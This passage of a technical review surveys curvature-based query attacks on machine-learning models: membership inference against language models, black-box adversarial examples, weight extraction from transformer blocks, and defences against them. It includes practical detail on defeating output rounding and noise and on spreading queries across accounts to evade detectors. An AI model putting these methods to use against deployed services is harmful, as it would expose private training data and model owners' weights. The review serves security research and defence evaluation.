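where the x̃_i are n neighbours and γ is a threshold. The left-hand side is the perturbation discrepancy with its sign reversed. They justify it without mentioning a Hessian. A word replacement that preserves meaning and grammar should leave a text about equally plausible, so a much lower loss on the original suggests that the model has seen it. The neighbours do the work of a reference model (the usual term for a shadow model in this literature), and the attacker needs no training data.

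Each neighbour differs from the original by one word. BERT, another gap-filling model, generates the replacements. Hiding the original word completely would let BERT turn "The movie was great" into "The movie was bad", so Mattern and colleagues leave the word in place and randomly blank out 70% of its embedding. They keep the 100 replacements that BERT scores highest, so the attack makes 101 queries per passage, including one for the original. Because it uses the top-scoring replacements instead of a random sample, it does not satisfy the conditions of Hutchinson's estimator even in principle.

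The target was a small version of GPT-2, fine-tuned on news summaries, tweets or Wikipedia excerpts. The reference attacks in the table compare the likelihood the target assigns to a text with the likelihood a single other model assigns to it.

| Attack | AUROC: news | AUROC: tweets | AUROC: Wikipedia | TPR at 1% FPR: news | TPR at 1% FPR: tweets | TPR at 1% FPR: Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
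| Loss threshold | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 3.5% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| Neighbourhood comparison | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.62 | 8.3% | 7.4% | 2.3% |
| Reference: GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 4.2% | 5.7% | 1.2% |
| Reference: similar data, better of two | 0.78 | 0.81 | not tested | 4.9% | 6.6% | not tested |
| Reference: data from the same source | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 18.9% | 13.9% | 11.7% |

Comparing a text's loss with its neighbours' losses clearly works better here than using its loss alone. Mattern and colleagues also say that their attack beats attacks that use reference models trained on imperfectly matched data. It does at low false positive rates, but an attack using one such model had a higher AUROC on tweets.

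On news, the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate rose from 3.0% with five neighbours to 8.2% with 50 and 8.3% with 100, so half the queries would have done almost as well. Replacing two words instead of one cut the detection rate to 4.1%, so the smallest possible step worked best, unlike with rounded image losses.

### SPV-MIA and its reference model

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration*, state the connection to curvature outright. Their attack, SPV-MIA, starts from the average of z'Hz and arrives at a score they call probabilistic variation:

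V(x) = (1/2N) Σ [p(x̃_n⁺) + p(x̃_n⁻)] − p(x),

where x̃_n⁺ and x̃_n⁻ are a pair of rewrites in roughly opposite directions. Implementers will need log probabilities in place of p. At a loss of 2 per token, which is typical of their LLaMA targets, a 128-token passage has a probability of about 10⁻¹¹¹, too small for single precision.

Two methods were tried for making pairs of inputs that are symmetric around the original text. The first adds Gaussian noise to the original token embeddings to make one input and subtracts the same noise from them to make the other. This pair is exactly symmetric, but the model has to accept embeddings as input. The second method makes two rewrites of the text. It masks 20% of the tokens and has T5 fill them in, which gives the first rewrite. For the second, it reflects each new token's embedding through the original token's embedding and uses the token nearest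 to the reflected point. This pair is only approximately symmetric, since the nearest token may be far from that point.

SPV-MIA then subtracts the same score computed on a reference model. To train that model, the attacker prompts the target with short pieces of public text, collects 10,000 generated passages, and fine-tunes the original pretrained model on them. The attack therefore needs access to that pretrained model, or to a service that fine-tunes it. With ten pairs, each candidate passage takes 21 queries to the target. Testing 1,000 candidates takes 31,000 queries, including the 10,000 used to generate passages, compared with 101,000 for neighbourhood comparison.

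The printed decision rule appears to have the wrong sign. It classifies a passage as a member when V on the target model minus V on the reference model is above a threshold. But V is negative when neighbours are less probable than the original, so members should have the lowest values. Suppose V is −10 for a member and −3 for a non-member on the target model, and −2 for both on the reference model. The differences are −8 and −1, so the rule would flag the non-member first. The published results suggest that the code uses the opposite sign, and reimplementations should too.

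Across four fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, SPV-MIA averaged an AUROC of 0.94 on Wikipedia text and 0.91 and 0.92 on two news datasets. Neighbourhood comparison reached only 0.63, 0.60 and 0.58 on the same targets. At a 1% false positive rate, SPV-MIA detected between 39% and 61% of members on average.

Almost all of the gain comes from the reference model. In an ablation on GPT-J and LLaMA, Fu and colleagues removed each component in turn. AUROC fell to between 0.63 and 0.66 without the reference model, but stayed between 0.86 and 0.92 without the curvature term, a drop of 0.02 to 0.04. Symmetry also made little difference. On LLaMA, the average AUROC was 0.944 with embedding noise, 0.930 with paired rewrites and 0.918 with ordinary neighbours. Fu and colleagues suggest dropping the curvature term to save queries, which would reduce the number per candidate from 21 to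 one. *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?* (2025), which uses SPV-MIA as its test attack, calls the calibrated variation signal a robust indicator of membership, although most of that signal comes from calibration against the reference model.

### Benchmarks that separate members by date or topic

The targets in these experiments were fine-tuned on small datasets, often for several epochs. Pretraining uses far more text, usually only about once, which leaves much weaker traces. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five attacks on the Pythia models, whose training text, the Pile, is public. On a sample of the whole Pile, neighbourhood comparison had an AUROC between 0.499 and 0.511 for models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. When Duan and colleagues altered a few tokens in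 members, the attacks classified the results as non-members with high confidence. Such attacks can therefore fail to detect that a model has learned a record's content in slightly different words.

Attacks had scored much higher on WikiMIA, a benchmark that uses Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. An attack can do well on it by recognising when a text was written. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a classifier that uses only which words a passage contains and never queries the model. It detected 94.7% of WikiMIA's members at a 5% false positive rate, far more than any published attack.

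Filtering can create a similar problem without any difference in dates. Duan and colleagues released their data as a benchmark called MIMIR, which has versions that exclude non-members sharing many word sequences with the training text. The remaining non-members are unusual texts, and a word-counting classifier can distinguish them from members with an AUROC of up to 0.86 on some splits. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (Yi and Li, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.70 for neighbourhood comparison on one of these filtered versions, using the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. Duan and colleagues had found 0.51 for a model of that size on the whole Pile.

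Wang and colleagues avoid both problems by stopping partway through training. They treat text the model has already processed as members and text still to come as non-members. The training order is random, so the two groups come from the same distribution, and word-counting classifiers perform at chance. All six attacks they tried on Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, including the plain loss, also performed at chance. They did not test neighbourhood comparison.

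*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative recent test of neighbours. It matched members and non-members of the OLMo 2 training data on vocabulary, and on date and quality where possible. A word-counting classifier had an AUROC within 0.02 of chance in every domain. Neighbourhood comparison averaged 0.59 over four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Perplexity, which ranks passages exactly as average loss per token does, reached 0.65 from a single query. Dividing the loss by the passage's compressed file size, a method from 2021, scored highest at 0.68.

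| Test | Members and non-members | AUROC: neighbours | AUROC: loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Pile, 12-billion-parameter Pythia | Random split | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| MIMIR, 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia | Non-members filtered for low overlap | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| WikiMIA, 128-word passages, four models | Different dates | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| OLMo-Detect, four models | Matched | 0.59 | 0.65 |

Neighbourhood comparison beats the loss only on WikiMIA, and that benchmark doesn't separate membership from date. Most of the signal in OLMo-Detect comes from collections of mathematics problems. On ordinary pretraining text, neighbourhood comparison scored 0.55 and perplexity 0.56.

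Comparing a passage with its own rewrites partly protects against a mismatched benchmark. Shi and colleagues built a second version of OLMo-Detect without the matching. Neighbourhood comparison's AUROC changed by at most 0.12 in any domain, while most attacks based directly on likelihood changed by 0.20 to 0.42. A neighbour usually shares the original's topic and period, so subtracting its loss removes part of their effect. Even so, neighbourhood comparison's AUROC rose significantly in five of seven domains.

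Better neighbours are unlikely to make neighbourhood comparison much more accurate for typical pretraining. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran LiRA with 128 reference models per attack on models of up to 1 billion parameters. With a single pass over a training set of the recommended size, the AUROC never reached 0.7. Hayes and colleagues regard this as a realistic ceiling for weaker attacks, including neighbourhood comparison. Repeating data raises the risk. Training one model with two passes over half the data, instead of one pass over all of it, increased the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.74.

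An auditor testing a whole book or website can pool many passages. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that these attacks work on language models only when passages are pooled. If scores are normal and independent, an AUROC of 0.55 for one passage becomes 0.90 for the average of 100. Pooling also magnifies flaws in the comparison. A difference in vocabulary that gives an AUROC of only 0.52 for one passage gives 0.69 for 100. Pooled audits therefore need closer matching than single-passage ones, and auditors should run a word-counting classifier on the same pools.

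### What current services return

To compute neighbour scores, an auditor needs the probability that the model assigns to text the auditor supplies. In 2023, Mitchell and colleagues wrote that most public interfaces provided this, with ChatGPT an exception. Yi and Li report that commercial interfaces now typically return only generated text. The minority that still return log-probabilities do so for only a few candidates per token.

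A short list of candidates can be enough in principle. The auditor submits the start of the passage, looks up the actual next token in the list, and repeats this for every token. For a 128-token passage, this would take up to 12,928 queries for neighbourhood comparison and up to 2,688 for SPV-MIA's 21 texts. The method fails whenever the actual token is missing from the list, which will happen most often for the replaced words.

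When a service returns only text, Yi and Li sample the next word 100 times at each position and use the samples to score the actual word. This takes 3,100 samples for a 32-word passage, before any rewrites. Sampling this way is also too imprecise to measure curvature. If each word had a probability of 0.1, the passage's estimated log probability would have a standard error of about 1.7. The same error enters every comparison between the passage and a rewrite, so adding rewrites doesn't average it away.

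## Adversarial examples and weight recovery from second differences

Membership attacks reduce each example's curvature to one number, the trace, which doesn't show the directions in which the loss curves. An attacker who wants to make a classifier err or to copy a model's weights also needs to know those directions.

### What the trace can and cannot tell an attacker

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. Finding one means choosing a change for each of the n pixel values. The Hessian's trace can't be used to choose these changes, because it stays the same when the Hessian's curved directions are rotated.

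In the two-class ReLU network, the trace can give an image's distance from the border between the classes, but not the direction to it. Since tr(H) = p(1 − p)‖s‖², an attacker who knows p and the trace can solve for ‖s‖. If the border lies in the same linear region as the image, its distance is |log(p/(1 − p))| / ‖s‖. With p = 0.6 and a trace of 24, ‖s‖ is 10 and the border is 0.041 away. Moving the image that far along s, with the correct sign, takes it to the border. Moving it equally far in a random direction typically changes the log-odds by 0.007, while reaching the border requires a change of 0.41.

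The gradient gives the direction, and can be estimated from the same pairs of queries used for a symmetric second difference. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, which shortens the step in sharply curved directions and lengthens it in flatter ones.

For a ReLU classifier attacked through its cross-entropy loss, curvature can't change the direction of the step much, because the gradient J'(p − e) and all the curved directions lie in the span of the differences between logit gradients. With two classes, the gradient and the curved direction both point along s, so curvature affects only the length of the step. With ten classes, it can turn the step only within a nine-dimensional space.

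### ZOO and the curvature of single pixels

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, attacked classifiers that return class probabilities. To make the model choose a class t, they searched for an image x that minimises

‖x − x₀‖² + c × max(max_{i≠t} log p_i − log p_t, 0),

where x₀ is the original image and c is a weight. The first term keeps the change small, and the second reaches zero once no other class is more probable than t.

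Each iteration picks 128 pixel values and queries the model with each one raised and then lowered by h = 0.0001. The difference between the two results gives the slope g_i of the objective. Combining them with the result for the unshifted image gives H_ii, a diagonal entry of the objective's Hessian. All 128 pixel values share that unshifted result, so estimating the curvature adds only one query to the 256 used for the slopes. The Newton version of the attack then moves each value by −ηg_i/H_ii, where η is a fixed factor, or by −ηg_i if the estimated curvature isn't positive.

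Chen and colleagues compared this with Adam, an optimiser that scales each step using a running average of past squared slopes and needs no second derivatives. Distortion in the table is the average Euclidean distance between the original and altered images.

| Attack | Distortion: Adam | Distortion: Newton | Minutes: Adam | Minutes: Newton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, any wrong class | 1.50 | 1.52 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
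| MNIST, chosen class | 1.99 | 2.06 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, any wrong class | 0.20 | 0.24 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| CIFAR-10, chosen class | 0.40 | 0.54 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

In all four settings, the Newton version was slower and distorted the images more than the Adam version, with almost the same success rates. Adam also uses momentum, and there are no figures for plain gradient steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of curvature.

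The objective may explain why curvature didn't help. Taking the difference between two log-probabilities cancels the normaliser, the only source of curvature inside a linear region of a ReLU network. The remaining curvature comes from the distortion term, whose second derivative is 2 for every pixel value. On MNIST, where the attack worked on pixel values directly, exact curvature would therefore have scaled every step equally.

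The estimates were probably also far from exact. At h = 0.0001, single-precision rounding of values between 1 and 2 can change a second difference by up to 24, but a slope by at most 0.0006. Dividing by such a noisy second difference makes the step lengths erratic, and a small positive estimate makes a step very long.

### Hessian-aware attacks

Measuring a full Hessian takes too many queries, so attacks that use more than its diagonal rely on rough estimates. *Hessian-Aware Zeroth-Order Optimization for Black-Box Adversarial Attack* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2018) used such an estimate to shape the probe directions. *AdvMind* (2020), a study of how to infer an attacker's aim from the queries, describes this method alongside two attacks that use only slopes.

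The attacker draws a normally distributed vector u and shifts the image along Au, where A is the inverse square root of the estimated Hessian. This moves the image further in flat directions than in curved ones. The slope along Au is g'Au, where g is the gradient. Multiplying this slope by Au and averaging over u gives AA'g, the inverse Hessian times the gradient. The attacker therefore gets a Newton step without estimating the gradient separately. Because a classifier's Hessian is close to singular, the attacker has to add a small multiple of the identity matrix before inverting it.

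Another option is to restrict the calculation to a few random directions. *Zeroth-Order Randomized Subspace Newton Methods* (2022) presents an attack that estimates the gradient and Hessian within a random subspace by finite differences and takes a Newton step there. In attacks on a convolutional network, it was competitive with the Hessian-aware method and more stable. Estimating the full Hessian takes about 200 queries in a ten-dimensional subspace, compared with 19 million for a whole CIFAR image. But such a subspace captures on average only 0.3% of the gradient's squared length, so the attack takes many small steps.

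### The 2026 comparison on MNIST

Qiu and colleagues, whose review of Hessian estimators came up earlier, also propose one of their own, called ZoVH. It queries the model at K randomly shifted inputs x + hu_k, where each u_k is normally distributed, and computes

[1/(K − 1)] Σ_k (L_k − L̄) u_k u_k' / h²,

where L_k is the loss at the k-th input and L̄ is the average of the K losses. Subtracting this average, instead of the loss at x, reduces the variance. ZoVH can also reuse the queries from the last few iterations, since the image has barely moved in the meantime. The same losses give the gradient, and a formula for inverting low-rank matrices gives the Newton step without an n-by-n calculation.

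Like the three-point Stein estimator, ZoVH always gives a trace of zero with Rademacher vectors, in this case because the deviations L_k − L̄ sum to zero.

Qiu and colleagues tested ZoVH in an attack on a small convolutional network trained on MNIST. All methods used three queries per iteration, and the results are averages over ten runs.

| Method | Curvature | Reuse of earlier queries | Iterations to success |
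|---|---|---|---|
| Plain random gradient estimate | None | No | 1,629 |
| HiZOO | Diagonal only | No | 1,045 |
| ZoAR | None | Yes | 538 |
| ZoVH | Full matrix, low rank | No | 536 |
| ZoVH | Full matrix, low rank | Yes | 403 |

The fairest test of curvature compares ZoAR and ZoVH with reuse, because both subtract an average and reuse queries from four iterations. Using curvature reduced the number of iterations by 25% and the number of queries from about 1,600 to 1,200. If the published spreads are standard deviations, the difference is about three standard errors.

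HiZOO's lead over the plain method is weaker evidence. Qiu and colleagues ran it with a smoothing factor of 10⁻⁸, which they suspect made it practically the same as a method without curvature in their language-model experiments. HiZOO also estimates slopes from symmetric pairs, whereas the plain method uses one-sided differences, and that alone could explain the gain. Qiu and colleagues didn't test Ye, Huang and colleagues' attack separately because, they say, HiZOO reduces to it at one setting.

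The curvature estimate in this experiment describes a loss averaged over a large neighbourhood of the image, not the Hessian at the image itself. With h = 0.5, a typical probe moves a 28-by-28 image by a Euclidean distance of 14. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is half the distance from an all-black image to an all-white one. The averaged loss may curve in many more directions than the loss inside one linear region, which may be why curvature helped here even though, by the local formula, it should add little. The results don't include the distortion of the final images, so an attack that succeeded sooner may have changed the image more.

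### Whether curvature repaid its queries

The evidence on whether curvature helps adversarial attacks is mixed. In ZOO, estimating diagonal curvature took almost no extra queries but made the attack worse. In the MNIST comparison, using it saved a quarter of the queries, but that result comes from one small network.

Estimating gradients with fewer queries has saved far more queries than using curvature. *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2019) replaced ZOO's pixel-by-pixel differences with differences along random directions and searched for the perturbation in a smaller space. This reduced the average number of queries by at least 93% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, without second derivatives. Even in the MNIST comparison, averaging and reusing queries cut the count from 1,629 to 538 before curvature contributed anything.

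Comparing methods by iteration count can hide the extra queries needed to estimate curvature. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter language model with 10,000 evaluations per method. HiZOO, which estimates curvature, reached an average accuracy of 67.7%, while the gradient-only method MeZO reached 72.9%. HiZOO uses three evaluations per step and MeZO uses two, so HiZOO took a third fewer steps. *ZOBA* (2026) describes a similar problem in attacks that seek one perturbation that fools a model on many images. Reliable estimates of blocks of the Hessian took so many queries that a small query budget allowed only a few updates. A variant that approximates Hessian-vector products by finite differences needed fewer queries.

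### How curvature exposes hidden weights

Recovering a model's weights is a different task, in which the directions of curvature are themselves the secret. Hasan and Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), demonstrated this in August 2026 on the feed-forward blocks of transformers. Such a block computes

F(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where φ is a smooth activation function such as GELU or SiLU. Each row w_j of W₁ belongs to one hidden unit, which responds only to movement of the input along w_j. The unit therefore contributes curvature in that direction alone. For a weighted sum c'F(x) of the outputs, the Hessian is

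Σ_j (c'v_j) φ''(w_j'x + b_j) w_j w_j',

where v_j is the column of W₂ that carries unit j's output. Changing c changes the weight of each term but not the matrices w_j w_j'. Hessians for different sums are thus different mixtures of the same ingredients, and an attacker with enough mixtures can work out the ingredients.

One Hessian isn't enough to recover the weight directions, because its eigenvectors can always be chosen perpendicular and the weight directions generally aren't. The blocks in the experiment also have 128 hidden units but only 64 inputs, so there are more weight directions than perpendicular eigenvectors. The method can't distinguish w_j from −w_j, since both give the same matrix, and it recovers the directions in no particular order.

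An attacker needs 2d² + 1 queries to measure a full Hessian with d inputs: one at x, two for each diagonal entry and four for each pair of inputs. For d = 64, this is 8,193 queries. Each query returns all 64 outputs, so the same queries give the Hessian of every output and of any weighted sum of outputs. Hasan and Vassilev formed 16 random sums without further queries. Measuring the 16 Hessians separately would have taken 131,088 queries.

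They then searched for 128 unit-length directions whose mixtures best reproduce the 16 Hessians, starting from several random guesses and keeping the best fit. The problem has too many unknowns to solve with fewer than five Hessians. With four, the search still reproduced the Hessians closely but found no direction accurately, so a good fit alone doesn't prove that the recovered weights are right. Accuracy rose steeply between eight and 16 Hessians and only slightly after that.

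### Results of the NIST study

Hasan and Vassilev attacked six small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, three with GELU and three with SiLU. They matched each recovered direction to a true one and averaged the absolute cosine similarities. The average was 0.92 for GELU and 0.94 for SiLU, and 87% of the GELU directions and 91% of the SiLU directions scored at least 0.90. They attacked all four blocks of one GELU model, and the block averages ranged from 0.89 to 0.94.

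Measuring curvature by queries reduced accuracy only slightly. For one GELU model, alignment was 0.920 with finite differences and 0.934 with exact Hessians computed from the weights. Most of the remaining error therefore comes from the search for directions.

Besides the directions, a working copy needs the lengths of the weight vectors, the biases and W₂. Hasan and Vassilev fitted these to the block's responses to 12,000 natural inputs and put the copied block into the original classifier. The resulting classifier agreed with the original on 93% of test images for GELU and 95% for SiLU, and its accuracy was 1.2 and 0.6 percentage points lower, respectively. The rest of the classifier was unchanged, which helps to keep agreement high. They don't report results for a copy fitted to the same number of responses without the recovered directions, so it's unclear how much the directions contributed.

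### The rounding and noise test

The main experiments used h = 0.01 and unrounded outputs. Hasan and Vassilev then tested two disturbances on one GELU model, with 16 Hessians and a fixed random seed. In one test they rounded every output to four decimals, and in the other they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001.

| Step size h | Alignment: rounding | Share at 0.90 or more: rounding | Alignment: noise | Share at 0.90 or more: noise |
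|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0% | 0.33 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 0.39 | 0% | 0.33 | 0% |
| 0.10 | 0.69 | 31% | 0.40 | 0% |
| 0.20 | 0.91 | 86% | 0.75 | 41% |
| 0.30 | 0.92 | 87% | 0.91 | 88% |

At h = 0.01, the attack failed under each disturbance. An alignment of 0.33 is close to chance, because random directions would score about 0.3 after the same matching. At h = 0.30, recovery was about as good as without any disturbance.

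The trade-off between noise and truncation explains the pattern. The effect of output errors on a second difference scales as 1/h², so raising h from 0.01 to 0.30 shrinks it 900-fold, and the block is smooth enough that the larger step adds little truncation error. The added noise has about 3.5 times the standard deviation of the rounding error, so it should need a step about 1.9 times as large to reach the same accuracy. In the table, noise at h = 0.20 does give roughly the same alignment as rounding at h = 0.10.

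An attacker can find the right step size without knowing the true weights. In both tests, the step with the best alignment also had the smallest error in reproducing the measured Hessians, and the attacker can compute this error. Each additional step size takes 8,193 queries, for a total of 40,965 for all five. The tests used a single model and steps no larger than h = 0.30, so they don't show how much rounding or noise a larger step could overcome.

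### Direct access to the block

The attack assumes much more access than an ordinary model service offers. The attacker chooses the 64 numbers that enter an internal block and reads the 64 numbers that leave it, normally without rounding. The attacker also knows the block's dimensions and activation function. Hasan and Vassilev suggest that an attacker could get such access when a company runs parts of a model on separate machines. Someone who can only submit images and read class probabilities can't set the block's input freely. The layers before and after the block also add their own curvature, as does even a normalisation step just before it.

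Blocks that use ReLU don't have this leak, because their outputs have no curvature except where a unit switches on or off. In a ReLU classifier, input loss curvature comes from the softmax and lies along differences between logit gradients, not along the weights of individual units. Attackers can still recover the weights of ReLU networks by locating the boundaries where units switch, which they detect from the same jumps in slope that spoil curvature estimates.

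### Gated blocks in current language models

Many language models use gated blocks, which Hasan and Vassilev leave to future work. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (Shi and Fu, 2026) extends weight recovery to these blocks. A hidden unit in a gated block computes φ(w'x) × (r'x), the product of an activated gate and a second linear function. Its Hessian contains a term in ww' and a cross term, wr' + rw', but no term in rr'. Only the gate direction w therefore has a term of its own, and the attack searches the measured Hessians for these gate directions.

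Queries at x and −x provide most of the remaining information. Half the difference between the two outputs doesn't depend on the sign of w, so it reveals the gate's magnitude and the second function. Half the sum of the outputs then determines the sign of w.

The initial stage takes 9.9 million queries to the block, and the full procedure takes 28.5 million for some layers. With 64-bit arithmetic, Shi and Fu reproduced the responses of six layers of Qwen3-0.6B with median errors below 0.001%, for all 1,024 inputs and 128 of the outputs. They also recovered all 8,192 gate directions of a Llama layer, restricted to 256 of its 2,048 inputs, and a full Gemma layer with a median error of 0.5%.

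Lower precision weakened the attack but did not stop it. When Shi and Fu ran a Qwen layer in 16-bit arithmetic (the bfloat16 format), the median error was 4.6%, only 2% of the recovered weights matched exactly, and the attack missed some gate directions. In a separate test, they rounded only the returned outputs. As in the NIST study, a step that works for exact outputs is far too small for rounded ones, so they raised h from 0.003 to 0.3 for 32-bit outputs and to 5 for bfloat16. The median errors were 0.8% and 8%, respectively.

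Shi and Fu queried the blocks directly. They stress that nobody has shown how to obtain a block's responses from a complete model's final outputs.

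## Defences and how to test them

A company that offers a model through an API can make curvature harder to measure by changing the model's answers, restricting queries or training the model differently. Most published tests of these defences used attacks that estimate slopes or search at random for adversarial examples, so their results may not apply to methods that use second differences.

| Defence | What it changes | Tested against curvature estimates? |
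|---|---|---|
| Rounding, or noise added to outputs | Returned values | Yes, but only on an internal transformer block |
| Random logit scaling | Returned values | No, only adversarial examples |
| Gradient confusion | Returned values | No, only adversarial examples |
| Detection of similar queries | Access | No, only adversarial examples |
| DP-SGD (differentially private training) | The model | Yes, in the membership attack of Ravikumar and colleagues |

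### Noise, rounding and repeated queries

Rounding to four decimals barely affects honest users. It stopped the NIST weight-recovery attack at small steps but not at larger ones. It may protect a ReLU classifier better, because larger steps cross more of its activation boundaries.

Random noise also favours larger steps. Suppose that each returned loss has independent noise with standard deviation σ, and an outsider sends each of the three images in a symmetric difference r times. The noise in the curvature estimate then has standard deviation

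√(6/r) σ/h².

The two-class example has a curvature of 24. With σ = 0.01 and h = 0.037, reducing the noise in the estimate to 10% of that curvature takes about 56 queries per image, or 168 queries for one direction. With h = 0.001, it takes about 100 million queries per image.

The same noise barely affects a loss-based attack, which doesn't divide by h². The losses at p = 0.99 and p = 0.6 differ by 0.5, so noise of 0.01 hardly matters even with one query. A defence can therefore defeat the curvature attack but still leak most of the membership information.

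A service can also fix the noise for each input, for example by seeding the random number generator with the image file. As with rounding error, repeating a query does not average this noise out. Every probe direction also shares the error at the original image. With σ = 0.01 and h = 0.037, this shared error contributes a standard deviation of about 15 to the curvature estimate, however many directions the outsider uses.

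An outsider can get around this defence by averaging over many near-copies of an image. Changing one pixel value by one level produces a new file with new noise, but in the two-class example it changes the loss by only about 0.0003. The service could give near-identical images the same noise, but noise that is constant across the stencil cancels, because the weights 1, −2 and 1 sum to zero. To keep distorting the estimate, the error has to vary across the stencil in a way that averaging over nearby images doesn't remove.

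### Random logit scaling

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) proposes multiplying all logits by a random positive number m, drawn anew for each query. This keeps the classes in the same order, so accuracy doesn't fall, but it raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power m. With m between 0.5 and 10, a true probability of 0.6 can appear as anything from 0.55 to 0.98.

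Honest users get less reliable confidence scores. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, the average calibration error, which measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, rose from 0.027 to 0.040. This matters in medicine, for example, where a doctor may act only on confident predictions.

Dashtbani and colleagues also tested an attacker who averages repeated answers. They used Square, an attack that tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. It succeeded on 40% of images with one query per step, 55% with ten and 74% with 100. The defence therefore made the attack need more queries but did not stop it.

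Averaging the reported losses gives the wrong curvature. In the two-class example at p = 0.6, the scaling produces noise in the loss with a standard deviation of about 0.16. Even after that noise averages out, the estimate at small steps tends to 188 instead of 24, because the average loss over random values of m has a different curvature from the original loss.

An outsider who knows the range of m can do better. The largest of 100 reported log-odds for the same image is, on average, 9.9 times the true value, so dividing it by 9.9 recovers the true log-odds to within about 1%. Doing this at all three points with h = 0.037 takes 300 queries and estimates the true curvature of 24 with a standard error of about 3. This calculation assumes that the interface returns the scaled logits without rounding. Dashtbani and colleagues describe such a setting, in which the attacker also knows how the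 defence works and can repeat queries, but they didn't test this attack.

### Gradient confusion

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) replaces randomness with a repeatable distortion. For each query, the service uses the model's logit gradients to compute altered probabilities. The alterations are meant to mislead an attacker who follows the slopes of these probabilities, steering them away from the direction that lowers the model's confidence. The service keeps the top class the same and limits the total change in the probabilities.

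They compared the defences on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, allowing the Square attack 1,000 queries per image:

| Defence | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Images attacked successfully |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99% |
| Noise added to the input | 1.0 | 81% |
| Noise added to the logits | 0.6 | 64% |
| Random logit scaling | 0 | 47% |
| Gradient confusion | 0 | 31% |

Repeating a query doesn't help against gradient confusion, because the distortion is the same every time. On a vision transformer, the Square attack succeeded on 34% of images in the standard test, 24% with averaging, and 30% with a variant that reverses direction whenever it gets stuck.

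The defence leaves accuracy unchanged but alters the probabilities that users receive. On ImageNet, the absolute changes summed to 0.58 on average, compared with 0.33 for random logit scaling. A total change of 0.58 can lower the top class's probability by 0.29. The average also exceeds the stated limit of 0.5, perhaps because the method rescales the probabilities after the optimisation. Computing the logit gradients adds about 15% to the time per query.

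The explanation for the defence's success is incomplete. On ten CIFAR-10 images, the slopes an attacker would see deviated from the true ones by about 25 to 28 degrees on average, but a small step in a direction 28 degrees off still achieves 88% of the best possible reduction in the margin.

A defence that misleads an attacker about direction also may not hide membership, because a membership attacker needs only a score that differs between models trained with and without an image. The attacker has the shadow models' weights and can apply the same defence to them, so the scores being compared will have similar distortions. How much of the curvature signal survives the defence is unknown.

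*Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense*, a 2025 study, is closer to the membership setting. It tests output defences against LiRA and attacks based on loss and entropy. One defence is MemGuard, which adds small, deliberately chosen changes to the returned probabilities. Results against these attacks are a better guide to privacy than results on adversarial examples, but they don't show how a stencil would perform.

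### Returning only the label

If a service returns only the predicted class, an outsider can't compute the loss or its curvature. But honest users also lose the confidence scores. Dashtbani and colleagues note that adversarial attacks can still succeed using labels alone, although they typically need thousands of queries instead of dozens.

Labels can also leak membership. An outsider can measure an image's distance from the border between classes by searching for the point where the label changes. In a two-class ReLU network, that distance depends on the same two quantities as curvature, the model's confidence and ‖s‖, but in a different way.

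### Query limits and detection

The published curvature attack sends 80 queries per image, and LiRA sends two. Under a limit of 1,000 queries a day, testing 10,000 images would take 800 days with the curvature attack and 20 with LiRA. A better estimator reduces this difference. If a service allowed ten near-identical images per target, an outsider could still take symmetric differences along four directions. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example with nine equal eigenvalues, the standard error from four directions would be 23% of the trace.

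A service can also look for the stencil itself, because its images are nearly identical. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a system that converts each query into a compact representation and compares it with others from the same account. The paper also reports evading Blacklight, another similarity-based detector, with a modified adversarial attack. These detectors can raise false alarms when honest users submit similar images, such as stills from a security camera.

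Curvature queries are in one respect easier to disguise than those of an adversarial attack, which usually depend on earlier answers. The attacker can choose all the shifted images in advance, shuffle them with those for other targets, and spread them over weeks or several accounts. A detector that examines only one account's recent queries may then miss them. A detector that looks for accounts sending many images near a class border would also tend to miss shifted copies of confidently classified images.

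### Training with differential privacy

DP-SGD changes the model instead of its answers. During training, it limits how much each example can affect an update and adds random noise to the update. Its privacy guarantee uses ε and a second parameter, δ, which allows a small exception to the ε bound.

Ravikumar and colleagues trained ResNet18 models with DP-SGD at ε = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and at every multiple of five from 10 to 50. They set δ to 0.00001, capped each example's gradient at length one, and trained for up to 20 epochs. They ran the LR version of their query-only curvature attack on these models, fitted the curve given earlier to its AUROC, and concluded that the close fit validates their theorem on curvature and privacy.

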